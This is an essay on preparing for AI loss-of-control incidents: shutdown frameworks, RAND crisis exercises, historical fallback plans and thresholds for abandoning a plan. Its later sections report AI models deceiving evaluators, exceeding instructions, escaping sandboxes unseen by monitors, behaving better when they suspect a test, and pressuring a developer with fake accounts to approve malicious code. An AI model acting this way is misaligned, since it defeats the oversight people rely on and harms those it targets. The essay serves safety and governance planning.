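Handling an emergency takes more than switching off a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) sets out a framework for incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and only work done beforehand to prevent the situation can help.

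The framework treats accidents and adversaries differently. In an accident, thousands of AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, though none is trying to escape control. Breaking the connections between them ends the problem. For this, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like trading halts on stock exchanges. An AI working against its operators will adapt to whatever they try. In that case, officials would take increasingly severe steps, each approved by more senior people, and keep every step in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

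Institutions at each level would have different duties.

| Level | What to prepare | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company or data center | Automatic shutoffs, isolation, speed limits on AI decisions, points where a person must approve | Some of it, such as OpenAI's Control Room |
| National government | Power to order shutdowns across sectors, ready-made ways to split networks, emergency control of compute | In the United States, export controls and the kill switch bill |
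| Several governments together | Agreed procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in different countries | Draft agreements |

After containment, responders must remove the threat before turning anything back on, or the incident will start again. Recovery comes next, and Gruetzemacher would judge it partly by whether it preserves legitimate government and leaves people able to change course later.

The most severe measures include shutting down power and production across whole regions, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that officials use a measure only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. This would prevent overreaction to accidents. Against an adversary that is getting stronger, though, waiting for the damage to accumulate could be fatal, so officials should compare the cost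 with the damage they expect. Let q be the chance that an incident will become a catastrophe, D the damage if it does, e the share of that damage that containment would prevent, and C the cost of containment. Acting is worthwhile when

q × e × D > C

With invented values of D = 1,000, e = 0.5 and C = 100, officials should act once q exceeds 20%. If good backups reduced C to 25, they should act once q exceeds 5%. Preparing for a shutdown therefore lets officials start one on weaker evidence, and they will often have only weak evidence.

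Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework leaves out detection and verification and needs much more work before anyone could put it into practice. These omissions are large because an official who can't tell an accident from an attack doesn't know whether to reset the system or keep it off.

### What RAND's players found missing

RAND has been putting officials in roughly that position. Girven reports that by October 2025, its Infinite Potential project had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours. RAND has since run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

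Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the players act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players discuss what to recommend, then discuss it again after the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record which judgments the players struggle with and which capabilities and plans they wish they had.

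Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading through systems worldwide.

In all four runs, the players' first problem was working out who had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if it was China, but they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they couldn't do both. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

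The players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they had no list of those systems and no established way to work with the companies that made and ran them. They lacked a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI, since most of the expertise is in private companies. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to Beijing that officials would have set up and used before the crisis. In one run, players realized that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate any of this.

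Players in other scenarios had similar trouble finding out what was happening. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have already built it. Players needed to judge whether such technical claims were true. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, and identifies better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

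Much of this concerns d, the chance of noticing a failure in time. Players in three very different crises kept asking for better information, while most debate about emergency powers is about the switch. Governments could start improving their information without agreeing about AI risk or giving anyone a new power.

The exercises are weaker evidence about which capabilities would work. RAND designed them to find out which capabilities players wanted, and the players never got to try the ones they asked for. Only 17 of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials; the rest were analysts. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players some of the missing capabilities in future runs, which would be a much better test.

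### Running things without the AI

Backups are the least controversial of these preparations, though they can take years. A hospital that has replaced its schedulers with an AI can't quickly hire and train new ones. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to plan now for operating through a shutdown. Under the kill switch bill, officials writing the rules would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model.

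Brian Jackson of RAND makes a broader case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026). He argues that complex, tightly connected systems have accidents nobody can foresee, and that adding AI agents to them will probably cause more. A country's net gain from AI is therefore its benefits minus the damage.

Suppose one country starts benefiting from advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units a year, but the leader loses 4 of them to accidents while the more resilient follower loses 2. The follower catches up eight years after the leader started, when both have 48 units. These numbers are invented, and the example applies only if a two-year head start doesn't permanently decide the contest. If it does, resilience to ordinary accidents won't help the follower much.

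Resilience is still an unusually good hedge because it helps in so many futures, including those in which alignment goes well. It could also help against more than one kind of catastrophe. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defenses able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against one controlled by a rogue state or a single company. Backups for food and power fall well short of such defenses.

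Gruetzemacher calls resilience politically tractable because it requires neither a slowdown nor a solution to alignment, yet governments have mostly not done the work. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for this kind of preparation, but the public can't tell whether its plans would work after a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

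### Could someone abuse the switch?

A standing power to halt AI could be misused or hijacked. A president could use it to punish a company or shut down a service that critics rely on. Hackers, or an AI, could seize the controls and turn off systems that hospitals need. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this objection in its title. An international Off Switch would be riskier still, because whoever controlled the world's compute could decide who gets to use advanced AI.

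Vague rules would make a kill switch easier to abuse. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it is still unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development to pause, so lawmakers may feel pressure to legislate before answering these questions.

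The U.S. House bill contains safeguards. The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, choose a response proportionate to the incident, and report to Congress. The company must preserve the model, so a mistaken shutdown wouldn't destroy it. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which the secretary must decide within five days, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders, which is sensible because the emergency power would be of little use if a company could suspend it by filing a petition.

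The appeals may protect less than they seem to, because only the company can bring them. Anthropic chose to cooperate in June, and other companies that need the government's goodwill might do the same, leaving their users with no way to object. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders. Congress could fix this by having orders expire after, say, two weeks unless a court renews them.

Engineers can make the controls harder to seize. Gruetzemacher suggests giving power systems physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network, and requiring two people to authenticate in person before restarting the systems. Some RAND players likewise thought shutdown switches might have to be physically built into machines. Gruetzemacher also wants a compromised circuit breaker to disconnect the system by default. An attacker could then still cause an outage, but couldn't use the breaker to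 keep a dangerous AI running.

Governments already have such power, which weakens the objection. The Commerce Department used it in June through an order, and *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* from Just Security noted that the government had not made the order public. A law with stated triggers, reports to Congress and a route to court would be harder to abuse, provided Congress also stopped officials from using export controls to get around it, which the current bill doesn't do.

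## What do war plans and pandemic playbooks show about prepared fallbacks?

Armed forces and health ministries have planned for emergencies for much longer than AI companies have. Some of their plans had no usable alternative, and in other cases hardly anyone used the prepared response.

### Branches and sequels

American military doctrine has two words for prepared alternatives. A branch is an alternative within an operation, for use if events don't go as expected. A sequel is the next operation, which depends on whether the current one ends in success, stalemate or defeat.

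Suppose an army plans to cross a river by a bridge and take the town on the other side. If the enemy blows up the bridge, the army can switch to a branch plan and cross at a ford upstream. Planners also prepare sequels for after the attack on the town. The army might pursue the enemy if the attack succeeds, lay siege if it stalls, and withdraw to a defended line if it fails.

Transition plans contain both branches and sequels, though usually not under those names. Hobbhahn's switch from reading a model's written reasoning to other control techniques is a branch, because the company is still trying to build the same AI. AI 2040's Plan B is a sequel to failed talks. Sequels to stalemate seem rarer. Lifland's sequence, for example, has none for talks that drag on for two years without succeeding or failing.

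The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* applies the same idea on a larger scale. It treats contingency plans as branches and sequels to campaign plans, which cover daily operations outside combat. So a war plan is a fallback for when everyday deterrence fails. Officers write it before a crisis and, as The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning* explains, have to modify it to fit the crisis that comes.

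According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, commanders are responsible for planning and must stay involved in it. Planners identify their assumptions and decision points. They wargame the options before choosing one, and commanders keep assessing the plan afterwards. This process covers most of the five tests for a fallback, but officers haven't always followed it.

### Germany's missing plan

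On August 1, 1914, as Germany mobilized, a report from London suggested that France might stay out of the war. Kaiser Wilhelm asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, whether Germany could fight only Russia. Moltke said no. According to HistoryNet, he replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised" and that the existing arrangements had taken a year to complete.

The German general staff renewed its mobilization orders every spring. It also kept a plan for sending most of the army east, which Moltke cancelled in 1913. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), the cancellation in effect prevented Germany from fighting Russia without also fighting France. HistoryNet notes that Moltke didn't mention the eastern plan to the Kaiser.

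This story is easy to overstate. The report from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and because France was Russia's ally, Germany probably couldn't have fought only Russia. Moltke may have had good reason to think the eastern plan wasn't worth a year's work every year. But dropping it took the choice away from the Kaiser, who seems to have learned this only when he wanted to use the plan. Anyone who stops maintaining a fallback should at least tell the person who would have to order its use.

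### The first integrated nuclear war plan

In 1960 the US military produced its first comprehensive nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Top commanders and White House scientists objected to how destructive it was, and it appalled Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary the next year, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007). The Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

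Some of this destruction came from hedging. Weapons can fail or miss, and the planners may have wanted as much as a 97% assurance of destroying the first 200 targets. If each weapon has a 70% chance of destroying its target (an invented figure), a planner needs three per target to reach 97%, because 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. So the plan had plenty of backups in case bombers didn't arrive, but it gave the president almost no options for a smaller attack.

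In September 1961 President Kennedy received a briefing on the US nuclear war plan, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). It described an attack on targets across the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", although the crisis at the time was over Berlin, so White House staff had to work out alternatives during the crisis. One memorandum, described in the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), set out step-by-step political and military actions meant to avoid general war if possible. But officials also briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike (Burr, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, 2001), which suggests that people without a prepared alternative may invent a worse one.

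McNamara wanted a "controlled response", and the next version of the plan had separate tasks and options but was still massively destructive. In 1974, 13 years after Kennedy's briefing, civilian officials were still directing commanders to develop a range of attacks from limited to major. The plan changed slowly, even though McNamara disliked it, because military staff had to work out each new option in detail. Nobody has carried out any version, so there is no evidence about whether a limited nuclear attack would have stayed limited.

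Rasser's complaint about missing remedies suggests that the US government's power over frontier AI has some of the same weakness. Officials could design such remedies now, before they have to choose in a hurry between doing nothing and shutting a model down.

### The pandemic playbook

The US military also plans for pandemics. *Pandemic Influenza and Infectious Disease (PI&ID) Response*, from USNORTHCOM, the command that defends North America, is formally a branch of a broader plan for helping civilian authorities. The White House had a separate document that became much more famous.

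Officials at the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president, wrote the 69-page *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* in 2016. Diamond and Toosi (2020), in *Trump team failed to follow NSC's pandemic playbook*, report that the officials wanted the next response to go better than the world's fumbled early response to Ebola. The playbook lists questions to ask, the agencies that can answer them, and the decisions that may follow.

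The Trump administration didn't follow the pandemic playbook when Covid arrived. Under the playbook, officials should have started buying medical supplies, activating agencies and agreeing on a public message in mid-January 2020, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*. In Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'*, officials who had served under Presidents Bush and Obama told ABC News that the government already had plans and failed to execute them.

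Administration officials replied that the playbook's advice was dated (KFF Health News, *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House*, 2020) and that newer plans had replaced it (Mediaite, *Trump WH Reportedly Ignored Obama-Era NSC 'Playbook' for Pandemic Response*). Some said they were following a strategy from the Centers for Disease Control. Politico couldn't tell whether the administration had overlooked the playbook or deliberately chosen a different course (quoted in Raw Story, *National Security Council gave Trump a 69-page pandemic plan three years ago*, 2020).

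Neither side was neutral, since many of the critics had worked on the earlier plans and the officials were defending themselves in an election year. Nobody can say how many lives the playbook would have saved, because the government might have carried it out badly.

The evidence about ownership is better. The new administration was briefed on the playbook in 2017 but, as The Independent reports, never took it through the full approval process. The playbook therefore had no official standing with the people who would have had to use it. Outgoing officials also ran a pandemic exercise for their successors in January 2017, but according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning*, no one interviewed argued that a single meeting could have dramatically changed events three years later.

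Handovers between administrations could be a serious problem for AI plans too. AI 2040's treaty would have to survive at least two presidential elections before anyone moved toward superintelligence. A new president could keep the treaty but ignore the instructions for what to do if it fails.

### Rehearsals and empty shelves

The US government also rehearsed a pandemic shortly before Covid. In the exercise series, called Crimson Contagion, a strain of bird flu known as H7N9 had begun to spread steadily between people. According to slides from the City of Chicago (2019), the series started with a two-day discussion inside the health department (HHS) in January 2019 and ended with a four-day exercise in August. By then the players included local, state and federal agencies and private companies.

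HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a simulated influenza pandemic in which 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. Its first key findings concern legal authority, funding and planning. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge, there wasn't enough money, and states had trouble getting protective equipment. The same problems occurred a few months later in the COVID-19 pandemic.

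So a rehearsal can find real faults even when it simulates a different emergency from the one that comes. But the after-action report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first Covid case, and the government had too little time to fix much. For AI, the gap between a drill and the emergency could be even shorter. A team that runs a drill should probably decide beforehand who will fix the faults it finds, and by when.

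Masks were a simpler failure. The national stockpile worked during the 2009 flu pandemic, when it gave out roughly 85 million N95 respirators, but officials mostly didn't replace them. In March 2020 it held about 1% of the masks the health department thought a severe pandemic would require over a year. Reserve capabilities for AI would need upkeep even if they were never used, because a team trained to investigate today's models may not understand next year's.

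### Planning for the wrong disease

Britain had a pandemic plan before Covid-19, but it was designed for flu. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, found that the four governments of the UK had focused too narrowly on flu, assessed risks badly and failed to learn from earlier exercises and outbreaks. According to Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*, the inquiry concluded that these failings led to more deaths and more lasting economic damage.

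The main strategy, which dated from 2011, concentrated on coping with a flu that would spread whatever anyone did, and included little on stopping a disease from spreading. Yet officials had held an exercise about MERS, a coronavirus, in 2016, so at least some of them had considered a coronavirus outbreak.

Preparing for flu was reasonable, because flu had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but it was a mistake to have no branch for any other disease. In assumption-based planning terms, the expectation that the next pandemic would be flu was a load-bearing assumption without a hedging action. Several AI plans depend on a similar assumption, that dangerous training will keep needing enormous data centers, and they should include a fallback in case that stops being true.

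The inquiry calls for a UK-wide exercise at least every three years and a single independent body responsible for preparedness, according to REHIS, a Scottish institute for environmental health. A permanent body could keep a plan in place when ministers change. But everyone else could also assume that the body is handling the problem, so it would need the power to make departments act on its findings. Three years between exercises seems fine for pandemics but would be far too long for AI.

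### Did better-prepared countries do better?

Covid allowed researchers to compare prepared and unprepared countries, which is impossible for nuclear war. Many used the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Johns Hopkins University and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, created the index (Maruta and Moyo, 2022, *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*). It came out in October 2019 and ranked the United States first.

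At first, countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have more deaths, whereas they should have had fewer if preparedness saves lives. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found weak positive correlations with deaths, 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for a similar assessment from the World Health Organization (WHO). According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests gave results unfavorable to the index.

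Defenders of the index pointed out that high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both. For 183 countries, they took estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) and calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of Covid at the US rate

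For example, suppose two countries each had 300 excess deaths per 100,000 people. One has an old population, and US rates would have produced 300 deaths there, so its ratio is 1. The other has a young population, and US rates would have produced only 100, so its ratio is 3 and it did much worse than the raw figure suggests.

The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The correlation also remained after adjusting for income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found a similar result after correcting reported deaths for missing data and age. A 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths after 300 days, though the uncertainty ranged from no effect to nearly 20% fewer.

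The relationship between preparedness and deaths also changed during the pandemic. For major European Union countries and the UK, *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt 2022) found a correlation of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. An early assessment would therefore have linked better preparedness with more deaths, while one made in July 2021 would have linked it with fewer.

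The skeptics have good evidence too. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 preparedness indices across 177 countries and found no meaningful link with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. And when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those from the WHO or The Economist, the link between the overall index and deaths disappeared. They note that these other estimates rely more on reported deaths, which they were trying to avoid. That's a fair reply, but the result still depends on one institute's model. NTI staff also co-wrote the Ledesma study, so they were evaluating their own organization's index.

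A newer study of 59 countries suggests why people keep disagreeing. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but that the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. A high score may mostly reflect a country's money and working institutions, which would help in any emergency. Many islands also kept deaths low by closing their borders, whatever their scores.

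Ledesma and colleagues compared separate parts of the index with the mortality ratio. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, −0.27 for emergency planning, and only −0.12 for exercising those plans, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections by 40%.

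Drills may still be useful. The index relies on public information, which can show that a country held an exercise but may not reveal whether anybody fixed what went wrong in it. The United States had the highest score, a playbook and a recent large exercise, but its mortality ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this partly to states responding differently, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. Preparation probably saved lives in many countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain and seems to depend heavily on whether the government can carry out its plans and the public follows them.

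### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

None of these pandemic studies is about AI. Two AI strategy papers, *Superintelligence Strategy* and RAND's AGI Rideout, draw on the Cold War, but their arguments are about how rival countries behave, so we can't learn much from them about fallbacks for a misaligned AI.

A virus evolves, but a misaligned AI might also read the playbook and pretend to be under control. War is a closer comparison, since generals expect the enemy to study their plans. But Russia couldn't rewrite Germany's railway timetables in 1914, whereas a misaligned AI might be running the systems that people would need for their fallback. Some of RAND's players realized that this could be true of their communications.

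There are also far fewer cases to learn from, because the transition to superintelligence may happen only once. Pandemic researchers had death estimates from more than 170 countries and still couldn't agree on whether preparedness helped. Smaller AI incidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July, offer some practice, though only with AIs that people managed to stop. It makes sense to investigate these incidents as thoroughly as health officials investigate an outbreak.

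Covid lasted long enough for countries to change course, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could collect the governments' replies to its recommendations in time for the next pandemic. After a misaligned AI takeover, however, there might be no inquiry and nobody able to act on one.

The nuclear plan is the closest of the four cases in this respect. Nobody could test it, and a mistake in using it could have been irreversible. Still, scientists and commanders identified its main fault within about a year by reading it and thinking through what would happen if a president ordered it. People can examine an AI company's or a government's fallback in the same way if they are allowed to see it.

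## When should a plan be abandoned for its fallback?

When the Kaiser asked in 1914 for a plan to fight only Russia, his army had stopped updating that plan about a year earlier. Other fallbacks have deadlines too, and a deadline can easily pass while the primary plan still seems to be working.

### The timing condition

Before a fallback can help, somebody has to notice that the primary plan is failing, somebody has to decide to switch, and people have to set the fallback up. They finish in time only if

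warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to set up

Warning time runs from the first detectable sign of failure to the last moment at which the fallback would still work.

Suppose the first signs that alignment is failing appear 12 months before AIs could take over. Researchers need three months to be sure of the signs, governments then need four to agree on a halt, and inspectors need another 12 to locate the world's chips. The halt would begin after 19 months, seven months too late. Faster detection wouldn't fix this, because the inspectors alone would need all 12 months. If governments had located the chips beforehand and the inspectors needed only one month, the halt would begin after eight months, with four to spare.

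Inside a company, deciding to abandon a plan is often the slow step, and automation can remove it. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This works because hardly anyone would dispute the signal, but nobody has an equally clear signal for misalignment.

Waiting for clearer evidence leaves less time to act. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares this problem to the timing of border closures in a pandemic, which work best early, when officials know least. By the time they know more, the disease may have spread too far. So people usually have to decide whether to switch to a fallback while the primary plan might still succeed.

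### The switching threshold

They can make two mistakes. They can switch when the plan would have worked, at a cost F, or stay with a plan that then fails, at a cost L. Let q be the probability that the plan will fail. Staying has an expected cost of q × L, and switching has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. Switching is better when q × L is larger than (1 − q) × F, which rearranges to

q > F / (F + L)

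If F is 5 and L is 95, the threshold is a 5% chance of failure, so the planner should abandon even a plan that has a 94% chance of working. Similarly, people leave a building when the fire alarm rings even though most alarms are false.

Suppose a planner thinks a plan has a 20% chance of failing and runs a test. The test catches 70% of failing plans and gives a false alarm for 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 such plans, 200 would fail, and the test would catch 140 of them. It would also give a false alarm for 80 of the 800 sound plans. An alarm therefore means a 64% chance of failure (140 out of 220), and a clean result means a 7.7% chance (60 out of 780).

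A clean result lowers the chance that the plan is failing from 20% to 7.7%, which is still above the 5% threshold for switching. The planner should therefore switch whichever result comes back. With the same rate of false alarms, a test would have to catch more than 81% of failing plans for a clean result to justify carrying on.

The answer depends heavily on F, and much of the argument about pausing AI is about how large F is. Someone who expects a reckless rival to take the lead during a pause might set F at 20, which raises the threshold to about 17%. That planner should switch to the fallback after an alarm and continue with the plan after a clean result, so the same weak test becomes useful.

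L depends on the fallback, because it measures what a timely switch would have saved. L is 95 only if the fallback always works. If the fallback works 40% of the time, L falls to 38 and the threshold rises to about 12%, so a clean result would be enough to justify continuing with the plan. People with a poor fallback should therefore stay with a doubtful plan for longer, which is another reason to improve the fallback before anyone needs it.

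The formula also leaves out the option of deciding later. If a better test will be ready next month and the timing condition will still be met then, waiting has option value, which is the value of being able to decide with more information. A short pause can allow time to get the same information more safely. Its F is small because it is reversible, so starting one should require much weaker evidence than a permanent halt would.

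### A trigger that fired

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this improvement against the unauthorized behavior.

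Staff found the problem before release, and the company gave up a launch that was only weeks away, which is what a trigger is meant to make happen. But Jain's quoted explanation gives no figure for the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether the next model will face the same standard.

The decision was also less demanding than many a company might face, since withholding one version is much easier than halting research and OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra. The politics also helped, as AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier that month, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. All of this reduced F. OpenAI's pause in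 training and evaluation is better evidence that it will act when F is larger, because the company describes that pause as putting it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside the task. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made these changes by October 1 and could resume most testing. Stating the conditions for resuming is good practice, because people will agree to a pause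 more readily if they know what would end it.

### Models that suspect a test

The example above assumed that a test's accuracy doesn't depend on what the model believes. In December, AISI published evidence that this assumption is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

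*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra, according to the article, solved math problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

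AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (isolated environments) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

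A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave normally, so the important question is how much the suspicion changes its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a cheating shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, only dropped from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task, but people who rely on tests should worry about this pattern.

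Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much a clean result should lower q.

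Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect. Its results moved in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly could therefore set off a false alarm.

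Still, people shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because the model thought it was in a simulation. In the incident behind AISI's pause, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. The investigators recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

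So when models suspect a test, an alarm keeps most of its value as evidence, but a clean result becomes less reassuring. Suppose a better test catches 90% of failing plans. With the earlier numbers, a clean result would leave a 2.7% chance of failure, low enough to carry on. If models that suspect the test behave well enough to lower the catch rate to 50%, a clean result would leave a 12% chance. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. Until the reason is known, a developer should be slow to treat the improvement as grounds for carrying on.

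### Signposts outside the company

Planners can depend less on such tests by watching the outside world for signposts, the warning signs used in assumption-based planning. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies mostly lack outside signposts and that the companies have no agreed responses for when prevention fails.

Mengesha gives the policies credit for clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. But each policy covers one company and sorts dangers into separate categories. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger for cases such as a model that copies itself out of a company's servers but then fails to improve itself, or a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. In such cases, cloud providers, rival developers and officials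 would be discussing what to do for the first time, or without knowing how the others were deciding. An outside signpost might be the number of serious cyberattacks that investigators trace to AI agents, which no company could lower by retraining its model to do well on a test.

Mengesha also cites experiments in which players contribute money to prevent a shared disaster. When they don't know how much they have to raise, contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Developers who disagree about where the danger begins, and can't see how the others would respond, may similarly fail to cooperate.

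The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority, with a library of possible crises. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans listing what would trigger them to act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. A company could post a bond that it would forfeit if its trigger was met and it didn't act. A basic version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises.

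The registry's main benefit would probably be faster decisions. Health officials already have rules on how quickly countries must report an outbreak, and nuclear regulators have a standard scale for rating accidents, so nobody has to invent them in the first days of a crisis. The registry is only a proposal, though, and companies could file impressive plans that they lack the means or the intention to carry out. Companies also benefit from being vague when they bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, signposts decay into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

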